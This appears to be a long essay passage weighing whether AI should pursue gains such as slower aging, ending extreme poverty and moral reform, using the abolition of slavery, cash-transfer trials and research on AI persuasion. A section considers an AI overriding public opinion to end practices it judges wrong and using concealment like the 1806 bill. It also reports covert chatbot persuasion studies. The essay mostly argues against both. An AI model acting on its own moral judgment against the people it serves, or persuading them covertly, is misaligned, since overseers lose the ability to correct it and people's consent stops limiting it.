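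Nick Bostrom made the case in a story, *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005). A dragon demands thousands of human lives every day. Since nobody can defeat it, people organize trains to deliver the victims, and wise men say that the dragon gives life its meaning. When engineers build a missile that can kill it, the king realizes how many people died while his subjects were making excuses. Bostrom is criticizing the habit of finding virtues in whatever cannot be changed, and some praise of mortality does look like that. Some people now say that death at 80 gives life its shape, but if everyone lived to 150, few of them would propose killing people at 80 to restore it.

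Bostrom's fable is less helpful about what follows, because it ends with the celebrations, before anyone has had to live in a kingdom with far fewer deaths. People can also remove a dragon and leave everything else in place, whereas inheritance, careers and the succession of generations all depend on aging. Bostrom gives a good reason to distrust the claim that aging is a blessing, but life without it would still be unfamiliar.

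### Between treating disease and ending aging

*Tragedy and delight* explains why it would be difficult for an AI to provide only the familiar benefits of slower aging. Slower aging would make illness rarer at every age, and might relieve as much suffering as antibiotics did. But the same treatment would unavoidably lengthen lives, perhaps eventually to 150, which many people find unnerving.

Health can improve to some extent without an equal increase in lifespan. Fries and colleagues use the term "compression of morbidity" for cases where the age at which people first fall ill rises faster than the age at which they die, so that they spend less of their lives sick. Some people are already sick for only a small part of their lives. Donner and colleagues cite a study in which people who lived past 110 had age-related diseases for about the last 5% of their lives, compared with 18% for a comparison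 group. If everyone were as healthy at 90 as the fittest 90-year-olds are today, each person would be in a condition that people already know and approve of. Living to 90 would also match the median ideal lifespan in Pew's survey.

Medicine seems unlikely to stop there. *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) recounts a radio debate in which the biologist David Sinclair called fears of extreme lifespans a false alarm, because medicine could add perhaps 30%. Kass answered that modest success in science tends to lead to much more. De Grey, who wants radical life extension, thought Kass was right. An otherwise healthy woman of 100 with early heart disease will ask for the treatment she had at 80, and her doctor will have no better reason to refuse it than before. Amodei suggests that once lifespans reach 150, people may reach "escape velocity", the point at which research adds years to their lives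 faster than those years pass.

Lifespan may also have a biological limit. Efimov and colleagues also modeled a treatment that removed every cause of aging except the mutations that build up in the body's cells. Median lifespan would then be somewhere between 146 and 194 years, mainly because the brain and heart cannot replace the cells they lose. The model covers only a few organs and assumes that nobody learns to repair the mutations or replace the cells. Such a limit would be the point where medicine had failed to extend life further, and people would still have to decide whether they wanted to live beyond it.

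Time would limit the pace of change more dependably. The oldest person on record, Jeanne Calment, died at 122. If a drug stopped aging completely tomorrow, an 80-year-old who took it would take 42 years to reach that age. Population and pensions would change sooner, but societies would have decades to see how careers and families adapted before anyone reached an unprecedented age. Withdrawing the drug would be much harder, because healthy people would then grow old and die, and few voters would accept that. Rules about retirement, inheritance and terms of office are far easier to revise, so caution might do more good in setting those rules than in limiting the treatment.

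## Ending extreme poverty

Nine people in ten already live above the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, whereas nobody has lived without aging. The line is $3.00 a day at 2021 prices, adjusted for what money buys in each country. According to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026), 811 million people live below it, and their share of the world's population has not changed since 2019. Living above the line does not guarantee comfort, as nearly half of humanity, 3.7 billion people, live on less than $8.30 a day.

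The number of people counted as extremely poor depends partly on where the poverty line is set. When the World Bank raised the line from $2.15 to $3 a day in June 2025, the total rose by 125 million although nobody had become poorer, according to Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025). But extreme poverty has fallen over the long term from about 2.3 billion people in 1990, according to the World Bank's *Poverty*, mostly because of growth in East and South Asia. More than half of those who are still extremely poor live in countries where extreme poverty has risen over the past ten years. The World Bank's *Extreme Poverty* projects that the global rate will reach about 15% by 2050 if countries continue on their current paths.

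Ending extreme poverty seems the most familiar of the gains people hope for from AI. Billions of people have lived outside extreme poverty, and hardly any account of human values treats hunger as good. The necessary food, clean water and vaccines already exist. If distribution is the only obstacle, an AI that avoided every unfamiliar outcome could still help to end extreme poverty. The simplest test of this argument is to estimate what it would cost to give poor people enough money to escape extreme poverty.

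### What transfers would cost

Raising every poor household to the old $2.15-a-day poverty line would take less than 0.2% of world output if officials knew exactly how far each one fell short. They don't, because household surveys in poor countries typically reach no more than one person in 10,000, and families have a reason to underreport their spending if they expect to receive money for it.

*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of a program that could work with limited information. A government would survey a small sample of households in detail, learn how living standards vary with things officials can check, such as what a house is made of, and use this to set everyone's payments. The cheapest way to reduce the number of poor people is to pay those just below the poverty line and neglect the poorest. The payments are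 therefore designed to reduce the total shortfall below the line, which sends more to the households that seem poorest.

In 23 countries with half of the world's poor, cutting the poverty rate from 12% to 1% in this way would cost $170 billion a year. With perfect information it would cost about $31 billion, and a basic income for everybody would cost nearly $900 billion. Extending the targeted program to the whole world would cost about 0.3% of global output, or roughly $318 billion a year according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. An October 2025 draft by Sahoo and colleagues used the $2.15 line and found that the $3.00 line would cost 1.5 times as much, so the current target may need closer to 0.45% of global output. Delivering the money would cost extra.

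That is still a small share, but someone would have to pay it every year, and much of the money would have to cross borders. *Shortfall of domestic resources to eradicate extreme poverty by 2030* (2024) cites a finding that countries with less than $2,000 of output per person could not end extreme poverty themselves even with a 50% tax on incomes above $10 a day. Meanwhile, aid grants for poverty reduction fell by 8.7% between 2023 and 2024, according to the United Nations' *No poverty*. AI could improve the targeting, and if it doubled world output, the same program would take half the share, but neither change would make anyone willing to pay.

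### A cash-transfer trial in Kenya

Giving people money might also fail for economic reasons, for instance if prices rose or recipients stopped working. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues tested this in 653 villages in western Kenya between 2014 and 2017 (*General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, 2022). The charity GiveDirectly identified more than 10,500 poor households by their thatched roofs and paid each about $1,000, which was about three-quarters of what such a household spent in a year.

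The researchers randomly chose which villages would receive the money and varied how many were chosen in each area, so they could measure the effects on neighbors. Eighteen months after the payments began, households that had received nothing were spending 13% more than they otherwise would have, about the same gain as recipients. Local businesses sold more and paid more in wages. Prices rose by only 0.1% on average, and recipients worked about as much as before. Each dollar of transfers raised local economic activity by about $2.50.

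These results are good evidence against the worry about idleness, at least for a single payment. They are weaker evidence about a national program, because the money came from abroad and amounted to less than 0.1% of Kenya's output, too little to move the exchange rate. Sahoo and colleagues warn that international transfers on the scale they describe could move exchange rates. Paul Niehaus, an author of both studies, co-founded GiveDirectly, which is a possible source of bias, but the trial's random assignment and public registration give some protection against it.

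On this evidence, a cautious AI would have little reason to reject transfers. They leave families, villages and jobs much as they were, and governments can stop them. But someone kept just above $3.00 a day by a yearly payment is still very poor. Countries that have raised incomes further above that level did it through economic growth, which changed families, villages and jobs far more.

### How China became less poor

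In a 2022 report, the World Bank and a Chinese government research center estimated that almost 800 million people in China had left extreme poverty over four decades, measured by the older line of $1.90 a day. This was close to three-quarters of the global reduction in extreme poverty. For each family, it meant familiar things like enough to eat, a solid house and children in school.

China changed drastically. About one person in five lived in a town or city in 1980, and about two in three do now. Nearly 300 million people from rural households have taken work outside farming, many far from home. Because the state tied schooling and benefits to a family's place of registration, migrants often left their children with relatives. By 2010, about 60 million children were growing up without one or both parents at home. Incomes became much more unequal. By common estimates, air pollution came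 to cause more than a million deaths a year.

The order of events suggests that ending poverty does not require an upheaval of this size. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, before most of the migration, China's government let families farm their own plots again instead of working on collective farms, and harvests rose quickly. The economists Martin Ravallion and Shaohua Chen found that between 1980 and 2001, growth in the countryside did far more to reduce poverty than growth in the cities. A cautious AI could easily have approved the farm reform, since Chinese families had farmed for themselves until the 1950s. Factories and cities then raised many people's incomes well above the poverty line.

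Even that later change had precedents. Britain was the first country to industrialize, but China in 1980 could look at Japan, which was already rich and urban, and at South Korea and Taiwan, which were well on their way. An AI advising China could have learned from their mistakes, such as polluting their air. Poor countries today have even more examples to learn from, as long as they can still develop the same way.

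### Growth of 20% a year

Amodei hopes that poor countries can grow much faster. In his "dream scenario", their economies grow by 20% a year. Half of that growth would come from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. He cites as a precedent the growth of about 10% a year that several East Asian economies sustained in the late twentieth century. He stresses that none of this will happen by default. He is less confident about growth than about medicine, because corruption and weak institutions can make a good plan fail.

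Suppose a country starts with an income of $800 per person. If income per person grows at a steady rate g, then

years to reach a target = log(target/800) / log(1 + g)

For 2026–27, the World Bank classifies countries as low-income if their annual income per person is at most $1,175, and as lower-middle-income if it is above that but at most $4,635 (Shankar IAS Parliament, *World Bank Income Classification, 2026*, 2026). China's output per person is now about $13,000.

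| Yearly growth per person | Lower-middle income ($1,176) | Upper-middle income ($4,636) | China today (about $13,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 years | 36 years | 57 years |
| 10% | 4 years | 18 years | 29 years |
| 20% | 2 years | 10 years | 15 years |

Population growth lengthens these times. If the economy grows by 5% a year and the population by 2.5%, as in much of sub-Saharan Africa, the country needs about 73 years to reach upper-middle income. Population growth also makes Amodei's forecast look optimistic. He expects economic growth of 20% a year to bring sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 per person to China's present level in five to ten years. With the population growing by 2.5% a year, it would take about 12 years.

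The middle row is close to what some countries achieve now. According to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026), Viet Nam reached the upper-middle-income group in 2026 after its national income grew by an average of 10% a year between 2021 and 2025, largely through exports. But a country can also move up without becoming much richer. Togo did so in the same year mainly because a census found fewer people than expected, which raised its measured income per person.

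Growth at 20% would be much stranger. A child who started school at six would leave at 18 in a country with about nine times the income. Much of what families bought, such as refrigerators, medicines and bus tickets, would be familiar from richer places, but the way the country was run might be new. Amodei imagines "AI finance ministers and central bankers", though he also thinks governments should not hand over their economic policy to an AI. The East Asian planners whose success he cites were people, whom their governments could question and replace. AI advice that a minister is free to reject resembles ordinary expert advice. But if an AI's plan were too complicated for anyone in the government to check, the country would be governed in a way nobody has experienced.

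A country that chose 10% growth over 20% would reach upper-middle income about nine years later. That is a serious loss for people who spend those years poor, but transfers could keep most of them out of extreme poverty.

### An economy that does not need its workers

The difference from the past would be larger if AI did the work itself. Nearly all poor households have no productive asset except their ability to work. South Korea, China and Viet Nam grew by employing such people in factories that sold cheap goods to richer countries. If machines can make the same goods for less, poor countries lose the advantage of low wages before they have had a chance to use it. Amodei acknowledges this problem for countries that have not yet industrialized and leaves it to economists and policymakers.

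So far the danger seems limited. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in poorer countries at risk of automation and could make another 16.2% notably more productive. In rich countries, 14.2% of jobs are at risk. But these figures cover generative AI, which mainly threatens office work. They don't measure the threat from capable robots, which would compete for the factory jobs that countries relied on when they developed earlier. Even without robots, the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI could close a promising route to the middle class through call centers and entry-level work in software and finance.

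An economy that needs little labor could grow fast and still leave most people poor, as happened in Equatorial Guinea. Oil discoveries there brought average growth of more than 20% a year in the decade from the mid-1990s, yet a 2006 survey found about three in four people below the national poverty line. The oil companies needed few local workers, and the government did not depend on taxing ordinary people, so it had little reason to share the money. Norway also became rich from oil, but it already had a working democracy and a broad tax system when the oil arrived.

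Many individuals already live without working, including pensioners and students, but no large country has had most of its healthy adults living on payments from the owners of machines. Those owners might be foreign companies that the country cannot easily tax. An AI that measured familiarity only by what people consume would miss these differences and score a prosperous country without wages as close to present-day Portugal or Chile. People could come to like living without wages, and the Kenyan trial gives no sign that money makes them idle. But they would lose the power to bargain by withholding their work, and there is little experience to show what could replace it.

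Ending extreme poverty is a familiar kind of gain when it happens through transfers, better farming or better-paid work, but much less familiar when it happens through an economy that runs without the people it is supposed to help.

### An AI tutor in Sierra Leone

AI can also make poor people's work more valuable, and researchers have measured a gain in this area. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in 12 junior secondary schools in one district of Sierra Leone. Researchers randomly assigned 24 mathematics classes to use an AI tutor in half their lessons for eight weeks, and another 24 to continue as usual. Pairs of pupils shared a tablet or computer. Teachers planned the lessons and led the discussions, and the tutor mostly asked questions instead of supplying answers.

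Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more in the classes with the tutor than in the others, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), published for Google DeepMind, equates this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. This sounds more impressive than it is, because pupils in poor countries usually learn very little in a year. The 0.26 estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49.

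Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained most. The trial's estimates suggest that a pupil starting one standard deviation below the average would have gained only about 0.06. Each school also had a full-time monitor who charged the devices and fixed technical problems. Nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack regular electricity, and about nine in ten of the region's ten-year-olds cannot read a simple text. A cheaper tutor might reach more of them. The World Bank describes Rori, which teaches mathematics in Ghana by text message on basic phones. Rori produced nearly a year's worth of learning in eight months for about $5 a pupil.

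A child who understands fractions is about as familiar an outcome as AI could produce, and a school that dislikes the AI tutor can stop using it. It is harder to say whether the tutor will reduce poverty. The trial in Sierra Leone lasted nine weeks and measured test scores, so it could not show whether the pupils remembered the mathematics a year later or would earn more because of it. Their earnings also depend on whether employers still need those skills when the pupils leave school.

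## The abolition of slavery and later moral change

Most people already want an end to disease and poverty, so an AI that worked to end them would have their approval. Moral wrongs are harder to end, because the people who commit them often see nothing wrong with them. In 1750 few people in Britain objected to the slave trade. That year Parliament's *An act for extending and improving the trade to Africa* opened the trade to all British subjects, and its preamble describes the trade as "very advantageous to Great Britain". An AI that kept to the settled values of that society would have helped the trade grow.

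### How Britain turned against slavery

Enslaved people were the first to oppose slavery, and many escaped or rebelled. In Britain the Quakers, a small Protestant group, were the first to organize against it. They complained in a petition that a Christian nation was acting against "the principles of humanity and justice" (Forgotten Victorians, *Quaker Petition to Parliament for the abolition of the slave trade 1783*). Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, published his life story in 1789.

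The campaigners changed opinion largely by showing people what happened on the ships and plantations. Thomas Clarkson traveled more than 35,000 miles around Britain, according to It Wisnae Us' *The Campaign to Abolish the Slave Trade*, and the potter Josiah Wedgwood made cameos of a kneeling man in chains. In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions against the trade, with about 390,000 signatures. Clarkson estimated that 300,000 people gave up sugar from slave plantations. Many of them were women, who could not vote.

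Parliament moved more slowly. The House of Commons rejected abolition by 163 votes to 88 in 1791. In 1792 it voted for abolition after adding the word "gradual", but as HistoryNet recounts, the bill never became law, and British ships went on carrying tens of thousands of Africans into slavery each year. At 30,000 a year, that is 450,000 people between the 1792 vote and the 1807 act that banned the trade.

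Abolitionists achieved part of this success through concealment. In 1806 the government introduced a bill to stop British traders from supplying slaves to foreign territories. According to UK Parliament's *Parliament abolishes the slave trade*, William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, and his allies played down the bill's wider effects. Their opponents understood those effects only at the third reading, when it was too late to stop the bill.

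Slavery itself continued in the colonies until Parliament passed another act in 1833. Slaveholders had resisted for decades. Parliament overruled them but paid them £20 million in compensation, about 40% of the government's yearly spending. The roughly 800,000 people freed by the act received no compensation, and most had to keep working for their former owners, largely without pay, until 1838.

### What an adviser in 1750 would have recommended

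An adviser bound to majority values in Britain in 1750 would almost certainly have recommended more slave trading. Only a small minority of men could vote, but a wider poll would probably have had the same result, since there was no mass opposition before the 1780s. Even counting enslaved people might not have changed the result, because there were roughly half a million of them in the British colonies and about seven million people in Britain.

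The disagreement between value models described earlier would have been a better guide if someone had included a model of what enslaved people wanted. A planter who loses his workers suffers much less than a person who spends her life in slavery, so a rule that protects whoever does worst would have favored abolition. Without a model of what enslaved people wanted, the other models would have agreed, and the adviser would have seen no problem.

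Familiarity would not have protected people either, because slavery was one of the most familiar institutions in the world. People can have settled judgments about familiar conditions that leave out those who suffer most.

### Wrongs that may be going on now

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Williams (2015) argues that Western societies are probably committing a wrong comparable to slavery without knowing it. Nearly every past society committed such wrongs, and many of the people responsible sincerely thought they were acting well. Williams concludes that the present generation is very unlikely to be the first to get everything right.

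This argument is weakened by judging past societies by present values. If values merely drifted, every generation would still condemn its ancestors, and past moral change would be evidence only that our descendants will disagree with us. But abolition seems to be more than drift, because the enslaved objected at the time and the campaigners appealed to principles of justice that many Britons already held.

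Williams also has an argument from the number of possible mistakes. Suppose people are 95% sure that each of 15 practices, such as imprisonment on the present scale or legal abortion, is not catastrophically wrong. If the 15 judgments are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

so at least one is more likely than not to be wrong. The result depends on how the possible mistakes are related. If they all turned on the same underlying question, the chance of a catastrophe could be as low as 5%. If no two of them could be true together, it would be 75%. Williams thinks the real list is much longer than 15 and includes many opposites, such as punishing criminals too harshly and punishing them too leniently.

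Because of these opposites, there is often no safe choice. Williams considers a society that tries to have as little effect on the world as possible, which resembles a very cautious AI. Such a society might avoid some wrongs, but it would fail people who need help and never learn what it was doing wrong. Williams recommends faster intellectual progress and laws that later generations can easily change. As a warning, he cites an amendment that the US Congress passed in 1861. If the states had ratified it, it would have permanently barred the federal government from abolishing slavery.

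The treatment of animals is the most widely discussed candidate for a present-day catastrophe. Americans slaughter about 100 million pigs a year. Williams argues that if a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a person, and killing is wrong in proportion to consciousness, this is as bad as killing a million people. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), from the research group Forethought, suggests that the suffering of farmed animals may outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being over the past few centuries. Nobody knows how to measure a pig's consciousness against a person's, so such figures mainly show why even a small chance that animals matter a great deal would be important.

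Digital minds, meaning AI systems that might have experiences of their own, could be another case. As Forethought explains, people could err by owning, altering and deleting beings whose lives matter, or by giving full voting rights to beings whose numbers grow much faster than the human population, and so handing over control of society.

### Acting before people approve

If an AI concluded that farming animals for food was a wrong on the scale of slavery, some people would want it to end the practice even if most of the public objected. The best argument for this is that the victims would keep suffering while the public was being persuaded. After Parliament voted in 1792 to proceed gradually, British ships carried about 450,000 more people into slavery. The gradual approach did nothing for them, and it would have been strange to tell them that their captors' values had to change first.

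The main difficulty is that an AI that understands morality better than people do would look to them just like one that is confidently mistaken. Williams notes that crusaders and inquisitors killed and tortured for a God they called good. An AI convinced that abortion is murder and another convinced that banning it is oppression would have equally strong reasons to override the public, and at least one of them would be wrong.

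Abolition also supports this position less than it first appears to. Before Parliament abolished the slave trade by ordinary law in 1807, a large popular movement had demanded the change and the planters had spent almost 20 years arguing against it. An AI that overrode nearly everybody would be acting without popular demand, legislation or a long public debate. A good cause can also serve other ends. Later in the nineteenth century, European governments cited the suppression of slavery to justify conquering much of Africa.

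### Acting on what people would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should serve the wishes people would have if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they want to be, and had developed further together. In the simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in a sense he wants box B.

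Yudkowsky classifies extrapolations of a person's wishes by their distance from that person's present views. The distance is short if the person would readily agree once someone explained the conclusion, medium if they would need a long education first, and long if they would find the conclusion incomprehensible. The AI would need far more agreement among people's extrapolated wishes to bring something about than to prevent it.

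This proposal's great attraction is that it could reveal a wrong before society recognized it. John Newton took command of a slave ship in 1750 and saw little wrong with his work. In 1788 he published a pamphlet condemning the trade and his own part in it. If an AI could have predicted in 1750 that he would come to condemn the trade, his later judgment would have been a reason to stop him. The proposal also counts everybody's wishes, including those of enslaved people, and gives extra weight to wishes that are strong and consistent. Animals' wishes would not be counted, so their treatment would depend on how much people turned out to care about them.

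The main objection is that people's extrapolated wishes may diverge, and LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists this among the proposal's chief problems. Many planters knew slavery at least as well as Newton did, heard the case against it for 50 years, and defended it to the end. Perhaps they too would have changed their minds with enough further thought, but nobody can confirm that. Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open where people's wishes diverge, and to stop rather than guess where it cannot predict them. The AI might therefore do nothing in a bitter moral dispute, when people would most want its help.

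Yudkowsky warns against believing a politician who claims to follow Fred's deeper wishes while Fred protests, but hopes that an AI could extrapolate such wishes more reliably. Still, if an AI closed every farm because it predicted that people would one day be grateful, they would have no way to tell whether the prediction was correct or the AI's model of them was wrong.

### Helping people decide for themselves

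Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, defend a more modest role for AI, in which it informs people and helps them reason together while people make the choices. The strongest argument for this view is that people can still correct the AI if it is wrong, and abolition suggests that information can achieve a great deal. For example, defenders of the slave trade praised it for training sailors until Clarkson used ships' records to show that it killed many of them. An AI could have assembled that evidence in 1750, decades before Clarkson began.

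The main difficulty is that the people who suffer a wrong may have no part in the discussion and must wait while others deliberate. But AI might at least make deliberation faster and better. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested this with a system called the Habermas Machine. About five people each write down an opinion in private, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many statements that the group might accept. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system shows the group the draft that wins this simulated election. The participants then criticize the statement, and the system revises it.

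The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In 75 groups, one participant acted as a human mediator, with some training and the offer of a bonus if the group preferred their statement. The other participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs, though the machine also works in seconds. Groups that used it moved closer together on the issue, while groups that only exchanged opinions did not. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), the revised statements gave minority views more than their proportional weight.

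Later findings are less encouraging. In a study of 1,850 Germans, *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) found that people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) found in an experiment with 527 Americans that political dialogues with an AI did not generally improve attitudes toward the other side more than exercises without one.

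Finding common ground is also different from finding out what is right. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an objection by the critic Volpe that a system built to maximize consensus may work against deliberation. In 1792, the House of Commons found common ground on the slave trade by agreeing that abolition should be "gradual". This satisfied a majority of the members present but did nothing for the people on the ships. A mediator can give fair weight to everyone in a discussion and still produce a statement that is unfair to people outside it.

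### How strongly AI can persuade

An AI meant only to inform people might also change their minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In one experiment, participants rated a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. Elite debaters, who had helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid research time, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

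The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it provided. When the researchers restricted it to human speed and human-length messages, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without those limits, compared with 12 with them. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants could hardly tell the difference, as the share of false claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with their sense that the other side had made things up.

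The effects also faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In another experiment, the AI raised donations to a children's charity by 21 pence out of a possible £1, while professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence. Less than five months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

Covert persuasion during ordinary chatbot use appears much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. For some of them, it covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, their views had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after one openly persuasive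 conversation. On a yes-or-no question, these shifts equal about 1 and 21 percentage points. Four in ten of the people the chatbot was meant to persuade never encountered the topic, and the group as a whole rated the chatbot as slightly more biased.

These results make it less likely that a company could change a society's morals by secretly altering a chatbot's instructions for a few weeks. But the comparison probably exaggerates the lasting difference, because Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately after it ended. If that effect faded as much as the effects in the other study, it would shrink from 0.36 to about 0.05. They also used a restrained instruction on a single subject, and eight weeks is much shorter than the decades over which people's moral views usually change. A chatbot that had advised someone since childhood might have far more influence.

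### When assisted endorsement counts

Nobody forms moral views without influence from others, so an AI's help alone cannot disqualify an endorsement. Wedgwood's cameos influenced people too. How the AI changed people's minds matters more. An endorsement deserves more weight if people knew that the AI was arguing for a conclusion and on whose behalf, if its claims were true, if they also heard an equally capable advocate for the other side, and if they still agreed months later. Most of the opinion change that Hackenburg and colleagues measured would not meet the last of these standards.

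British opposition to the slave trade did much better. Clarkson's evidence was largely accurate, and UK Parliament's *Petitioning Parliament* shows that planters, merchants and shipowners submitted their own petitions and resisted in both houses. Opposition to the trade also lasted. Equiano and others who had been both enslaved and free could compare the two conditions from experience, which the woman in Paul's vampire example cannot do before she chooses. But the 1806 bill passed partly because some members did not understand what they were approving. People can be glad that it passed, but if an AI used the same tactic, they could no longer rely on their own consent to limit what the AI does.

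These standards are harder to meet for present candidates such as animals and AI systems. Animals cannot describe their lives, and developers can train an AI system to say that it is suffering or that it is content. An AI adviser might also have a stake in questions about digital minds. If it persuaded people that AI systems should have legal rights, they would have good reason to look for independent evidence before acting.

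### Familiar protections and new kinds of world

Abolition gave enslaved people what most people in Britain already had, such as wages and families that nobody could sell. It also brought other changes, as many freed people left the plantations, Jamaica's sugar production fell sharply, and planters brought in workers from India on harsh contracts. But nobody needed a new idea of a good life to see that freedom was better than slavery. An outcome-conservative AI could have supported abolition because it extended a familiar outcome to more people, so long as the AI's model of human values included enslaved people.

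Much of what animal welfare campaigners want is also familiar. Hens lived outdoors before the 1920s, and hundreds of millions of people in India eat little or no meat. Even ending animal farming would leave most of daily life recognizable, though Williams notes that about half a million American meat-processing workers would need other jobs. But if people have a duty to reduce the suffering of wild animals, they may eventually have to redesign whole ecosystems so that fewer animals starve or are killed by predators. Nobody has lived in such a world, and many people who oppose factory farms would be horrified by it.

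Digital minds would strain familiar protections in another way. A ban on cruelty could apply to them much as it does to animals, if people could tell what hurts them. But the rule of one vote per person depends on voters being unable to copy themselves. If a thousand digital voters doubled in number every month, they would outnumber 50 million human voters within 16 months. Laws against killing would also need rethinking, since it is unclear whether someone who switches off a digital mind and keeps a copy has killed it or only paused it.

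## A century of progress in ten years: the effect of speed

Britain took 55 years from the Quakers' petition of 1783 to end forced labor in its colonies in 1838. Forecasts about AI describe much faster change. Amodei uses the phrase "compressed 21st century" for his guess that, once powerful AI exists, biology will advance as far in five to ten years as it would have in 50 to 100 with human scientists alone. People would welcome many of these gains whenever they came. But even a goal that everyone endorses might produce an unfamiliar world if people achieve it faster than laws, habits and expectations can adjust.

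### Why ten times faster

Amodei thinks roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR. He expects AI to make them at least ten times as often, because they seem to depend more on skill than on money or luck. The same few researchers tend to make them, often on small budgets, and many could have come sooner. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene editor. Many discoveries are also independent of one another, so many copies of an AI could work on them at once.

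He also lists five limits that intelligence cannot easily overcome: cells and animals grow at their own speed, the necessary data may not exist, some systems are too chaotic to predict, laws and people's reluctance to change restrict what can be done, and some things are physically impossible. Some experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones, which is why he is very skeptical of a century's progress in a single year. He thinks trials of drugs that work well could take about a year, citing the COVID vaccines that regulators approved in nine months.

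The argument is more convincing for discovery than for testing. Insilico chose rentosertib as its candidate in early 2021, and more than five years later the drug's final trials have just begun. A drug with a larger effect would need smaller trials, but nobody can know how large the effect is before testing the drug.

### Many changes at once

MacAskill and Moorhouse extend the forecast to technology in general in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Worldwide research effort now grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that a century of progress in ten years would require it to grow about 600-fold over the decade, nearly doubling every year. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in their conservative scenario, research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

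Their century of progress is an average over all fields, so it could happen with no progress in medicine if mathematics, computer science and simulation advanced fast enough. A world could therefore experience all the disruption of a compressed century and get few of the cures that make Amodei's version attractive.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this pace by compressing the years from 1925 to 2025 into a single decade. In that decade, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. Thirty former colonies write constitutions within a year. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote of the real crisis that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

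A century of technological progress in ten years would cause trouble because people would not think or learn any faster, and elections and court cases would keep to their usual schedules. If everything sped up equally, nobody would notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the situation to living through the whole century's technology while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They worry that several decisions with lasting effects, about new weapons, the rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space, would come up within a few years of each other, but they do not conclude that fast progress is worse than slow progress.

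### The adjustment gap

A simple model shows when speed matters. Suppose technology changes living conditions by v units a year. Each year society also closes a fraction a of the gap it started the year with, by changing laws, retraining workers and getting used to things:

gap next year = gap this year + v − a × gap this year

The gap stops growing once a × gap equals v, so the lasting gap is v/a. With v = 1 and a = 0.1, society ends up 10 units behind, or ten years' worth of change. If v rises to 10 and a stays the same, the lasting gap is 100.

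A ten-year burst of progress ends before the gap gets that large. The table compares 100 units of change at two speeds, starting from no gap and with a = 0.1.

| | 1 unit a year for 100 years | 10 units a year for 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | 10 | 65 |
| Sum of the yearly gaps | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total harm, if harm is the square of the gap | About 9,000 | About 38,000 |

The second row counts against the view that speed is harmful in itself. In this model, each unit of change causes the same total maladjustment however fast it comes. If harm is proportional to the gap, the fast path does no more harm than the slow one, and its benefits arrive decades sooner. Speed adds to the harm only if doubling the gap more than doubles the harm.

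That condition seems likely to hold. If one factory closes, its workers can look for jobs at another, but they have far fewer places to go if every factory in the county closes in the same year. A large gap also makes permanent mistakes more likely, such as giving a ruler powers that nobody can later take back. Amodei himself says the pace he describes is probably close to the most that society can absorb without extreme turbulence, though he does not explain how he arrived at that limit.

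### What Chinese imports did to American regions

The growth of Chinese exports quickly brought cheaper goods, which nearly everyone wanted. China's share of American spending on goods rose from 0.6% in 1991 to 4.6% in 2007. *The China Syndrome* (2013), by the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, measured the effects by comparing 722 local labor markets covering the mainland United States.

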